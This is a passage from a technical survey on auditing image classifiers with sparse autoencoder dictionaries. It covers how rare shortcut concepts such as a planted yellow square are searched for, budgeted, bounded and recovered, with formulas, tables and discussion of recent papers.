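where $\mu_j(c)$ is the atom's mean activation inside the marked regions for concept $c$, and $\mu_j(\neg c)$ is the same for the regions of other concepts. Atoms that take up an unusually large share of the activity on the concept come first. Finally, a binary search finds the smallest number of top atoms, up to 64, on which a linear classifier keeps 95% of the accuracy it would have with the whole dictionary. Baker puts the cost at roughly 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some of the alternatives.

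The search does not require an image generator. An auditor could use real photographs, or paste a yellow square into ordinary ones. The method would need changes for small markings, though. ESSI counts a patch as part of the concept only if more than half of its pixels are inside the marked region, so it could completely miss a square smaller than half a patch. The accuracy target is also too easy to meet. If the square fills 1 patch in 196, a classifier that always predicts "no" is 99.5% accurate, and the search could stop at a single atom even if that atom was unrelated to squares. Giving the patches with the concept the same total weight as those without it would fix this.

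A query returns atoms even when the dictionary has no good match for the concept. ESSI sets its target relative to the full dictionary's accuracy, so if the full dictionary detects the concept poorly, a few poor atoms are enough to meet the target. An auditor should check the absolute accuracy, and treat a result with dozens of atoms as a sign that the dictionary has no clean match.

The main limitation of text search is that someone has to think of typing "yellow square". Matching atoms to a large vocabulary, as *Discover-then-Name* does, removes the need to guess, but it only works for properties that have a word CLIP associates with them. Browsing has neither restriction, but a person has to look at every atom on the list. It works best to browse first and then search. If browsing turns up one atom that fires on a yellow square, a query built from the images that activate it can find other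 atoms that carry the same concept, and the auditor can then suppress them all together.

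## What the audit budget counts

Browsing a dictionary of 32,000 atoms takes more time than most auditors have. The audit budget determines how far down the list they get, but it doesn't seem to have an agreed unit. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the phrase means the number of audits a team can conduct in a given period, where each audit checks how well people understand a piece of research. Studies closer to image classifiers usually use just "budget" and measure it in whatever is scarce in their setting.

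### Atoms, images, labels and computation

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for a model that predicts protein structures. They counted how many SAE atoms a language model has to judge for each interpretable one it finds. *Mind the Tail* (2026), which uses SAE concepts to choose data, counts the images it selects. Balayn and Soilis (2021) used crowd workers to interpret image classifiers, and compared cost with effectiveness as the number of images changed.

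Others count labels or computation. *PairAudit* (2026), which deals with graphs, counts the items that reviewers can see and label. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) counts queries to a language model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), an SAE audit of image generators, caps one stage at 80 samples because it probes each one at 38 blocks of the network.

These units are hard to convert into one another. Reading one atom may mean viewing five images. Labelling an image takes more care than glancing at it, since the reviewer has to answer a fixed question, such as whether the image contains a yellow square. Computation often takes the least time. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), training a baseline SAE for ten epochs on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes, took two to three minutes on one GPU. A reviewer who spends five seconds per image would need about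 three and a half hours to view five images for each of 500 atoms.

A budget that counts only one kind of work can also miss an increase in another. Jedryszek and Crook compared dictionaries trained from three random starting points and judged only the atoms that reappeared reliably. This cut the number of judgements per find from 8.3 to 1.9, but it required training two extra dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook expect that extra training to outweigh the saving for a panel as small as theirs, which had 141 atoms.

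### Recall at budget B

Let $C$ be a set of rare concepts that really are in the images. Recall at budget $B$ is

$$\text{Recall}(B) = \frac{\text{number of concepts in } C \text{ that the auditor identifies at a cost of at most } B}{\text{number of concepts in } C}.$$

The number means little without the unit of $B$ and the share of images that contain each concept. In a real audit nobody knows $C$, so researchers can measure recall only where they planted or labelled the concepts beforehand.

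For a single concept, three things have to go right. The dictionary has to recover the concept, the ranking has to put its atom within the budget, and the reviewer has to recognise what the atom's images show:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{recovered}) \times P(\text{within } B \mid \text{recovered}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{recovered, within } B).$$

With invented numbers, this might be $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. A perfect reviewer would raise the result only to 0.30, while a perfect ranking would double it to 0.48. With this dictionary, the result cannot exceed 0.6 however many atoms are reviewed, because the other 40% of concepts have no atom.

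The vertical bars in the formula mark conditional probabilities. The second factor is the chance of a good rank among concepts that the dictionary recovered, and the third is the chance of recognition among those that also ranked well. Measuring the 0.8 on common concepts such as wheels or dog ears and then using it for small markings would probably give too high an answer.

Published scores often measure only one of the factors. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, measures coverage, the share of labelled classes for which at least one atom reaches a set level of average precision. This method uses the labels to search the whole dictionary for a matching atom, so a high score is evidence of recovery, but an auditor without labels might never reach that atom.

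Jedryszek and Crook come closer to measuring the second factor. Their language-model judge would have passed 17 of the 141 atoms. With a budget of 17 judgements, an auditor choosing at random would expect to find two of these. Ranking the atoms by how reliably they reappear across dictionaries raised this to nine. A simpler ranking, by the share of an atom's activity that falls on its most common amino acid, raised it to 12, a recall of 71%.

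These figures overstate how good the rankings are, though, because the judge was biased. A crude rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted in each example did slightly better than the judge on the same test, and passed 16 of the 17 atoms that the judge passed. So the simpler ranking did well partly because it shared the judge's bias. Something similar could easily happen with images if the auditor ranks atoms by how alike their top images look and the reviewer passes atoms on the same basis.

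The atoms that the first ranking missed are more worrying. Five atoms tracked specific functional sites in proteins, such as places that bind zinc, and keeping only atoms that reappear reliably would have discarded four of them. These specialised atoms are the study's closest equivalent to a rare marking. Jedryszek and Crook therefore advise against using reliability as a hard cutoff, although five atoms are too few to show how often a cutoff would discard such atoms elsewhere.

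The third factor depends on how the reviewer works. The judge identified only 17% of a set of known examples when it had to answer within 16 tokens (word fragments), but 97% when it had 512. An auditor who plans to use AI agents as reviewers should first test them on known examples, and the same test would be sensible for human reviewers.

### What 1 in 10,000 costs

If a concept appears in a share $p$ of images, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ random images is $1 - (1-p)^n$. *Comprehension Audits* includes an easy case, in which a quarter of the audited items would fail and 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one. For $p = 1/10{,}000$, the same confidence takes about 46,000 images, and 95% confidence takes

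$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000.$$

Compare this with reading atoms from a dictionary of 32,000, at five images per atom:

| Plan | Images viewed | Time at 5 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, for a 95% chance of meeting the concept | 30,000 | 42 hours |
| Every atom in the dictionary | 160,000 | 222 hours |
| The top 500 atoms | 2,500 | 3.5 hours |

Reading the whole dictionary takes by far the most viewing of any plan. In the running example, it takes more than three times as much as looking at each of the 50,000 training images once. A dictionary saves viewing only if the auditor stops early, here after 500 atoms, and that works only if the atom for the yellow square is among them.

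With a random ranking, the chance of that is 500 in 32,000, or 1.6%. The same 2,500 views spent on random images have a 22% chance of including the square, so a random ranking is less likely to find it than using no dictionary. Ranking by frequency is even worse because it puts rare atoms last. The choice of ranking can also matter a great deal in other kinds of inspection. In *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes* (2026), 8.8% of inspected pixels were real classifier errors under one ranking and 52.4% under another, for the same scene and 15 site visits.

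One could also rank the images instead of the atoms. *Mind the Tail* includes a selector that gives image $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j\,:\,z_{ij} > 0} \frac{1}{\rho_j},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of images in which atom $j$ is active. An atom active in a tenth of the images adds 10 to the score, and a clean atom for the yellow square adds 10,000. Unfortunately, an atom that fires by accident in a single training image adds 50,000. The selector was a way to isolate the effect of favouring rare concepts when choosing data, and an auditor would need to filter out such accidents before using it.

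Even so, the comparison in the table understates how many images random viewing requires. Viewing 30,000 images gives a 95% chance that at least one contains the square, but the reviewer may not notice it. If the reviewer notices such a small marking one time in ten, the number needed rises to about 300,000. A single airplane with a yellow square in the corner also looks like just an odd photograph, so the reviewer needs to see the square again to suspect a pattern. A 95% chance of encountering at least three examples takes about 63,000 random images, and the second might come 10,000 images after the first.

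A clean atom lets the auditor see all five pictures side by side, which is probably a bigger advantage than the lower count. If the atom instead responds mainly to yellow road signs, its top images may include no squares.

The auditor also chooses how many images to view per atom. The same 2,500 views could cover 250 atoms at ten images each, which makes recognition easier but halves the depth of the search. They could also cover 1,250 atoms at two images each, but two images would often be too few to tell the square from the airplane. For a concept with only five examples in the data, showing more than six or seven images adds little.

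### Bounding what the search missed

Suppose the auditor has read 500 atoms, found a few shortcuts and stopped. How much is left in the part nobody looked at? Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, treat this problem for searches in general, with document review as their main example. The search splits the items into an included pool, which people review, and an excluded pool, which they don't. The share of all items that are relevant but missed is

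$$r = p_0 \times \eta,$$

where $p_0$ is the share of items in the excluded pool and $\eta$ is the share of that pool that is relevant. The auditor knows $p_0$ by counting. Estimating $\eta$ takes labels, and they have to come from the excluded pool.

Labels from the included pool, however many there are, cannot establish a limit on how many relevant items were excluded. Suppose two collections agree on every included item, but in one of them every excluded item is relevant. The included items would have the same labels in both collections, so no guarantee based on those labels can rule out the worse one.

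The basic audit draws $n$ excluded items at random and labels them. If none is relevant, then with 95% confidence

$$\eta \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This "rule of three" gives 59 labels for a bound of 5%, 299 for 1%, 598 for 0.5% and, as before, about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. A single relevant item in the sample loosens the bound considerably. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, an auditor labels 300 of 70,000 excluded sentences. If none of the 300 is relevant, at most 853 relevant sentences remain, with 97.5% confidence, but if one is, the limit rises to 1,287.

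An auditor could apply this to the 31,500 of 32,000 atoms that are unread. Reading a random 299 of them takes 1,495 image views, and if none shows a shortcut, then probably at most about 315 of the unread atoms do. This check is useful if the auditor is worried that the ranking is systematically bad. It doesn't cover concepts for which the dictionary has no atom.

To catch those, the auditor has to sample images, which takes a great many labels when the concept is rare. Suppose a query has found three pictures with the yellow square, and the auditor wants to know how many more are among the other 49,997. After 299 labels with no square, there could still be about 500, so the auditor can guarantee only that the query found at least 0.6% of the pictures with the square. A 1% bound on the missed share is uninformative for a concept that makes up 0.01% of the images.

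Certifying that the query missed at most one picture would take about 38,800 labels, or more than three quarters of the pool. A better sampling plan could reduce that number only to a limited extent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out $m$ or more missed items in an excluded pool of size $N_0$ takes on the order of $N_0/m$ labels, even if the auditor uses each label to decide where to look next. In this case, a plan with a 5% error rate that succeeds 95% of the time when nothing is missing needs at least 22,500 labels on average. The theorem covers guarantees that hold wherever the missed items are. An auditor who trusts another signal about where to look can use fewer labels, but the guarantee then depends on how reliable that signal is.

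Two further conditions make the audit harder to use in a search for unknown concepts. First, the auditor has to fix the search before looking at the audit labels. If the sample reveals a missed shortcut and the auditor improves the ranking, the new ranking needs a fresh sample. Second, the basic method assumes that every label is right. A reviewer who doesn't know about yellow squares will label a marked airplane as ordinary, and the bound on $\eta$ will be too low. If reviewers are known to catch at least 80% of relevant items, dividing the bound by 0.8 corrects for this, but nobody knows the catch rate for an unknown concept. Coverage audits are therefore better suited to a broad category that people can define in advance, such as any added marking or device, than to one rare concept.

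### The active budget is a different budget

Many SAE papers use "budget" for $k$, the number of atoms that may be active at once. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains TopK SAEs on vision models, is one example. An auditor can change how many atoms to read in an afternoon, but changing $k$ usually means training a new dictionary. The choice of $k$ can still affect what the auditor finds.

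The clearest experiment is by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They measured sensitivity, the chance that an atom active on one input stays active on another with the same meaning. They trained TopK SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 atoms) and three active budgets, with three runs of each. Then they checked whether rare atoms stayed active when GPT-4o paraphrased the text:

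| Active budget $k$ | Sensitivity of rare atoms | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points. It also lowered the largest dictionary's reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89, so an auditor who chose $k$ by reconstruction error would have picked the least sensitive setting. Varying the dictionary size changed sensitivity by only 1.9 points.

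Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to crowding at the cutoff. When $k$ is large, the scores just above and below the cutoff are very close, so a small change in wording can push an atom below the cutoff even if the network still represents the concept. Among the active atoms closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

The drop in sensitivity at higher $k$ is less serious for an audit than it sounds. With a fixed set of scores, raising $k$ can't deactivate any atom, since everything in the top 32 is also in the top 128. It adds weaker activations, which are easier to lose and so lower the average. Each value of $k$ in the experiment had its own trained SAEs, so this may not explain the whole drop, but lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that fewer images activate the right atom. An auditor who views an atom's top five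 images also sees its strongest activations, which tend to be the most reliable. The less reliable ones matter more when the auditor wants to count how many images contain the concept or suppress it everywhere.

The main experiment used GPT-2 and web pages, and the checks on other models also used language models and text. The size of the effect varied even among language models. When the dictionary and $k$ both grew fourfold, rare-atom sensitivity fell by 6.5 points in GPT-2 and by 5.8 points in Qwen, where it started at 0.987. "Rare" meant active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which is 50 to 500 times as common as the yellow square. Huang and colleagues left rarer atoms out of the averages because there were too few examples to measure them.

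*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) included much rarer atoms, some active on perhaps 1 in 130,000 word fragments. It found almost no relationship between frequency and sensitivity (a correlation of −0.06) in a dictionary of a million atoms. That dictionary came from a JumpReLU SAE, which doesn't limit how many atoms can be active at once, so the two results are compatible if crowding at a shared cutoff hurts rare atoms. The two studies disagree more directly about dictionary size. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries across seven types of SAE, though their dictionaries had up to a million atoms and the largest in Huang and colleagues' factorial had 12,288.

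The mechanism should carry over to any TopK SAE trained on images, because the selection rule is the same. The 14.8-point figure should not carry over, because images have no paraphrases. The nearest equivalent would be the same marking in another photograph, or in a different position or light. The limited evidence on images also shows a milder effect. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* raised the expected active budget from 8 to 16 on ADE20K. Reconstruction improved for every baseline SAE, and each kept at least 98% of its best score for matching labelled concepts. However, this comparison covers a much smaller range of $k$ and averages over all concepts, so it could hide a loss confined to rare ones. A direct test would be to paste the yellow square into a few hundred photographs, at slightly different positions, and count how often its atom fires at each $k$.

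## Theory of when a rare concept is recovered

An atom can be sensitive to the yellow square only if the dictionary has learned an atom for it. SAEs and classical methods both learn atoms by reducing the average squared error, and five marked images out of 50,000 barely affect that average.

### How much error an atom saves

Suppose a share $p$ of activations contain a concept with direction $d$ and strength $a$, and $d$ is at right angles to every atom in the dictionary. On those activations the dictionary can rebuild everything except the term $a\,d$, which leaves a squared error of $a^2$. On all the others, the missing concept costs nothing. A perfect new atom would therefore lower the average error by

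$$p\,a^2.$$

In practice, a new atom usually reduces the loss by less than $p\,a^2$. If an existing atom has cosine similarity $c$ with the concept, it can already cover part of the concept, and a new atom reduces the loss by only $p\,a^2(1-c^2)$. In an SAE with the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$, the reduction is at most $p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2$, and it is zero for a concept weaker than $\lambda/2$. In a TopK SAE, the new atom also takes one of the $k$ places on every marked image, displacing another atom.

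The yellow square has $p = 0.0001$ and $a^2 = 1$, so its atom reduces the average squared error by 0.0001. Wings appear in a tenth of the images. If the wing atom leaves a squared error of 0.01 in those images because wings vary in shape, a second wing atom that removed this error would reduce the average by $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, which is ten times as much. To match that reduction, the square would have to appear in 1 of 1,000 images or be about 3.2 times as strong.

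The missing atom is much easier to see in individual images. In a marked image, the square contributes an error of 1, a hundred times the leftover error from a wing. An auditor could sort the images by reconstruction error and look at the worst ones, although these would also include cluttered or corrupted images.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating atoms. If concept $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ atoms, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when it is present, the best dictionary with $N$ atoms solves

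$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots}\ \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

When every concept is a single direction of the same strength, each concept needs only one atom, so the solution gives one atom to each of the $N$ most common concepts. If the strengths differ, the order in which concepts receive atoms depends on $p_i a_i^2$ instead. The model assumes that each atom serves only one concept and that the directions of different concepts are at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate both assumptions.

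### Classical methods share the problem

Nothing in the calculation depends on the encoder, so an atom for the square is worth no more to K-SVD than to an SAE.

Convergence proofs for classical methods have often avoided the problem of rare atoms. *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (2017), for example, assumes that every atom is equally likely to appear. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, drop this assumption for two classical algorithms, one of which closely approximates K-SVD. They prove that both converge to the true dictionary even if some atoms are much rarer than others, but the guarantee requires a lot of data. If the rarest atom appears in a share $\pi$ of activations, the number of activations needed at each step grows in proportion to $1/\pi^3$, so making that atom 100 times as rare multiplies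 the requirement by a million. Ruetz and Schnass consider this bound somewhat pessimistic and expect that $1/\pi^{3/2}$ is achievable, which would reduce the multiplier to a thousand.

The theorem also assumes that the dictionary has exactly as many atoms as there are concepts, so concepts don't compete for atoms. It requires the initial atoms to be close to the true ones, or at least to point clearly to different concepts. A random start is unlikely to meet this requirement. If two atoms start near wings and none starts near the square, the algorithm may settle permanently on two wing atoms.

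One remedy is to replace atoms that contribute little. In experiments on small image patches in the *Proceedings of the third international Traveling Workshop on Interactions between Sparse models* (2016), an atom that stopped being used was never used again, and replacing it with the worst-reconstructed signal worked better than replacing it with a random atom. This rule suits rare concepts unusually well because it depends on the error on one activation, $a^2$, and not on the frequency $p$. A single marked image could start an atom for the square, and K-SVD would then update that atom only from activations that use it. However, a corrupted image could start an atom just as easily.

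*Dictionary learning* (2018) instead makes room by merging the two atoms that point in the most similar directions, then gives the spare place to the highest-scoring candidate. It would probably merge two nearly identical wing atoms, for example.

### One concept in a billion tokens

The best-known argument about rare concepts and dictionary size comes from work on language models. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained very large SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found atoms for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. They estimated that a concept seen once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of about a billion atoms.

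The estimate makes sense if concepts enter the dictionary in order of frequency and the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency of roughly $1/i$ (Zipf's law), so that a concept half as common is twice as far down the list. By the same rule, a dictionary for whole images would need about 10,000 atoms to recover the yellow square, while a dictionary for patches, where the square's share is 1 in 2 million, would need about 2 million. These figures are very rough because nobody has shown that visual concepts follow the same law with the same constant.

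Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, reply that an auditor who cares about one subject doesn't need a billion atoms. Their *specialised SAE* starts as a general one and then trains further on data from a chosen subdomain, in which the rare concepts are less rare. For physics, they began with a seed of only 9,200 tokens and used it to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a large collection of web text. They compared several ways of doing this:

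- BM25, a standard search formula, looks for texts that share words with the seed.
- Dense retrieval turns each text into a vector and selects those most similar to the seed.
- TracIn reranks the results, favouring texts whose gradients align with the seed's, so that training on them should also lower the SAE's loss on the seed.

Dense retrieval beat BM25, and reranking with TracIn improved the results slightly more. All of them beat further training on the whole collection, measured by how well the language model predicted physics text when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions.

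Their second change is to the training objective. In place of the average loss over a batch, they minimise the *tilted* loss

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on example $i$ and $N$ is here the batch size. As $t$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For example, let one activation in a batch of 10,000 contain the square and have a loss of 1, while the rest have a loss of 0.01. Under the average, the marked activation gets 0.01% of the weight in the next update. With $t = 10$ it gets about 67%. That addresses the frequency problem directly, but only in batches that contain the square, and it does the same for any outlier.

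In a test on children's stories with a dictionary of only 64 atoms, tilting lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error, as the formula suggests. On physics text, specialised SAEs had atoms associated with more of the rare tokens, and tilting increased that number further.

The headline result involves a classifier that infers a person's profession from a short biography. Its training data had only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues suppressed the atoms most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and profession:

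| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 atoms | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 atoms | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 atoms | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 atoms | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Without any suppression, the figure was 24.4%. The specialised SAE's lead of 12.5 points shrinks to half a point after retraining, except when the dictionary is small. More importantly, gender isn't a rare concept in this dataset, since nearly every biography reveals it. The experiment also used a balanced, labelled dataset to choose which atoms to suppress, and an auditor looking for unknown shortcuts wouldn't have one. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that specialised dictionaries help to edit a known concept, but weak evidence that they find rare ones. All of these experiments used language models.

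An image auditor could do the same by training one dictionary per class. Among airplanes, the square's share rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. But if the wings in the earlier example all belong to airplanes, their share rises from a tenth to 1, so a second wing atom still saves ten times as much as an atom for the square. The benefit comes from excluding concepts such as ship hulls and dog ears, which leaves more atoms for the concepts that remain. Choosing a subdomain also requires some idea of where to look, though auditing all ten classes would remove that requirement for shortcuts confined to one class.

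### Concepts that occur together

A dictionary can miss a concept that always occurs with another, even if neither is rare. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that no method can separate two such concepts from the activations alone. If every image with the yellow square also had a particular watermark, one atom for both would explain the activations perfectly. The auditor would have to edit the images to find out which of the two mattered to the classifier.

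The square and the airplane have a one-way version of this problem. Every image with the square shows an airplane, but most airplanes have no square. Write $d_1$ for the airplane direction and $d_2$ for the square's. Then

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = (z_1 - z_2)\,d_1 + z_2\,(d_1 + d_2).$$

Both sides describe the same activation. If $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, the left side uses two atoms and the right side uses only one, which points towards "airplane with square", so sparsity favours the right side. The airplane atom is then inactive on the marked images, even though they all show airplanes. This is called *absorption*, because the atom for the specific concept takes over part of the general atom's role.

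Absorption does little to stop an auditor from finding the square, because an atom for "airplane with square" would still rank the five marked images highest. However, suppressing that atom to test whether the classifier uses the square would also remove part of the airplane direction, so the airplane score would drop even if the classifier ignored the square. Adding the atom's direction to pictures of ships would be equally misleading. Pasting the square into the pictures themselves is safer.

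If there is no spare atom, the rare concept is absorbed into the common concept's atom. Peng and colleagues note that with one atom for the whole family, the best direction is the first principal component, which is mostly the general concept with a small contribution from each specific one. Suppose the airplane and the square have equal strength and the square appears on 1 of 1,000 airplanes. The best single direction is then about $d_1 + 0.001\,d_2$. This atom responds only about 0.1% more strongly to an airplane with the square than to one without it, so the images with the square would be scattered through its list.

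Peng and colleagues expect absorption to go away when dictionaries are large enough, and they have some evidence from text embeddings. In one family of concepts, an atom for the prefix "a" covered 96% of the examples with "ab" in a 512-atom dictionary. In a 2,048-atom dictionary, separate atoms for "ab" and other pairs had replaced it on many examples and its share fell to 24%, but with 131,072 atoms it was back at 95%. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries a larger $k$, which suggests that the main cause was too small a $k$. An auditor who finds absorption might therefore try raising $k$ before adding atoms.

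### Similar directions and curved concepts

The dictionary is especially likely to miss a marking that looks like something common. If the square's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the atom for yellow road signs, a separate atom for the square reduces squared reconstruction error by only 19% as much as it would without the road-sign atom, which already captures the rest.

Similar directions also make it harder to find the right code. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. Ruetz and Schnass cite a classical guarantee that a sparse algorithm can identify every combination of $k$ atoms if $2k\mu < 1$. With $k = 32$, this requires $\mu < 0.016$. But a dictionary for DINOv2-B with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions must have at least one pair with an absolute similarity of 0.032 or more, by the Welch bound. No training method can therefore meet the guarantee's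 condition at this size.

Ruetz and Schnass use a milder condition, that $\mu$ is at most a small multiple of $1/\log m$, where $m$ is the number of atoms, but they accept that the algorithm will fail on some unusual combinations of atoms. This is reasonable when the goal is low average error, but those combinations may be exactly what an audit for rare concepts is meant to find.

A concept may also need more than one direction. If its energy is spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, covering it takes $r$ atoms, and each saves only $p\,a^2/r$. For example, a marking whose colour and angle vary from image to image might trace a curved surface, and the five images could end up on several different atoms.

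Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent such a surface, or *manifold*. A small fixed group of atoms can span the space that contains it, or many atoms can *tile* it, each covering one region. In practice, the researchers mostly find a mixture of the two, with many redundant atoms that are each only partly selective. Someone who looks at these atoms one by one may not realise that they belong together. To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues fit a statistical model to which atoms tend to fire together and which tend not to. Five images would probably be too few for this method to work.

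Tiling a common concept can also use up the atoms that a rare one needs. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of atoms, even though the circle lies in a plane. Suppose a concept appears in a tenth of images and has a remaining loss of $n^{-0.25}$ on those images with $n$ atoms. Each further atom then reduces the average loss by about $0.1 \times 0.25 \times n^{-1.25}$, which falls below the 0.0001 reduction from an atom for the square only after about 83 atoms. In one of their simulations, a single curved concept took most of the atoms, and an SAE with 100 million atoms recovered only 3 million concepts.

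It is an open question whether this happens in real networks. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs did not tile the shape and the loss levelled off early. If real concepts vary in strength like this, tiling may not be much of a problem. Peng and colleagues also question whether curved shapes need a separate theory, since ordinary atoms with correlated weights can produce them.

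### What the encoder can separate

Even if the dictionary contains the right direction, the encoder has to activate it on the right images. This is difficult partly because of the amortisation gap, but the shape of the region where an atom fires also matters. Hindupur and colleagues show that an atom in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK atoms compete, which makes their regions more flexible, but they separate concepts by angle and use the same number of atoms for each concept.

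They tested both limits on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms had a perfect F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one it couldn't. In 128 dimensions, with clusters that varied in 6 to 126 directions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the number of directions.

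Their alternative, SpaDE, compares the activation with a set of learned points $w_j$ and activates those that are closest:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\|x - w_j\|_2^2\big)_{j=1,\dots,m}.$$

Sparsemax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero, so the number of active atoms can vary. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE had the cleanest atoms, including perfect ones for tench and French horns.

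This is promising for finding whole objects, but less so for small markings. Each class made up about a tenth of the images, and Hindupur and colleagues restricted their study to concepts that exclude each other, whereas a yellow square appears together with an airplane. The marked picture is probably much closer to other airplanes than to a ship with the same square, so an encoder that works by distance could easily group it with the airplanes. ReLU SAEs might do better, since adding a marking shifts the activation in a consistent direction.

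### When is the answer unique?

An auditor would also like to know that a second training run would give the same atoms. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign, under four conditions:

- Both rebuild the activations with low error.
- The atoms used together are different enough from each other.
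- Concepts occur in varied combinations.
- The data cover the possible strengths of those concepts densely.

The second condition is a version of the *restricted isometry property*,

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2,$$

for a small $\delta$. It says that the length of a code is close to the length of the activation it produces, which prevents two very different codes from producing the same activation. The classical property has to hold for every sparse code, and checking that is hopeless for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations of atoms that occur in pairs of real inputs.

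The yellow square fails the third condition, which requires that, for every atom in the dictionary, two inputs can sometimes share that atom and no other. Any two images with the square also share the airplane. The first condition requires low error on essentially every input, so an SAE with no atom for the square can have a very low average error and still violate the condition on five images. The theorem guarantees that two SAEs which reconstruct everything well will have matching dictionaries, but it does not guarantee that training will find the square.

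Even if two runs learn the same dictionary, they may not produce the same codes. With the atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $k = 2$, the activation $(1, 1)$ equals the first atom plus the second, but also 0.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. Both codes are exact, and an auditor who sees only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about which concepts are present. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, two runs of an ordinary TopK SAE had fairly similar dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between matched atoms, but they shared only about 27 of the 40 active atoms on a given patch. Their modified SAE raised this to about 30.

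Stability is a weak test for rare concepts in any case. Two runs that both miss the square agree perfectly about it.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic general result, that SAEs fail to recover the true concepts at ordinary levels of sparsity and succeed when the concepts are extremely sparse. Sparsity here means that few concepts are active in one input, not that a concept is rare across the dataset, so a rare marking in a busy photograph doesn't benefit. The paper proposes reweighting the loss, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation without recovering the concepts that produced it.

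### What a dictionary with too few atoms recovers

All real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every concept. Most uniqueness theorems do not cover that case, but the theory of Peng and colleagues does. They assume that a network builds each activation from at most $K$ of $M$ true atoms, and that these atoms satisfy the lower-bound half of the isometry property.

The first theorem concerns dictionaries that rebuild every activation exactly. If the inputs include every combination of $K$ atoms in enough variety, any smaller dictionary that does this must sometimes use at least $2K$ atoms at once. An exact dictionary that leaves out a rare concept, such as the square, therefore needs more atoms for some inputs.

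SAEs don't describe everything, however, and the second theorem allows for this. Number the true atoms from most to least common, and let

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

be the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit into a dictionary of size $m$. Every dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible then recovers each atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary.

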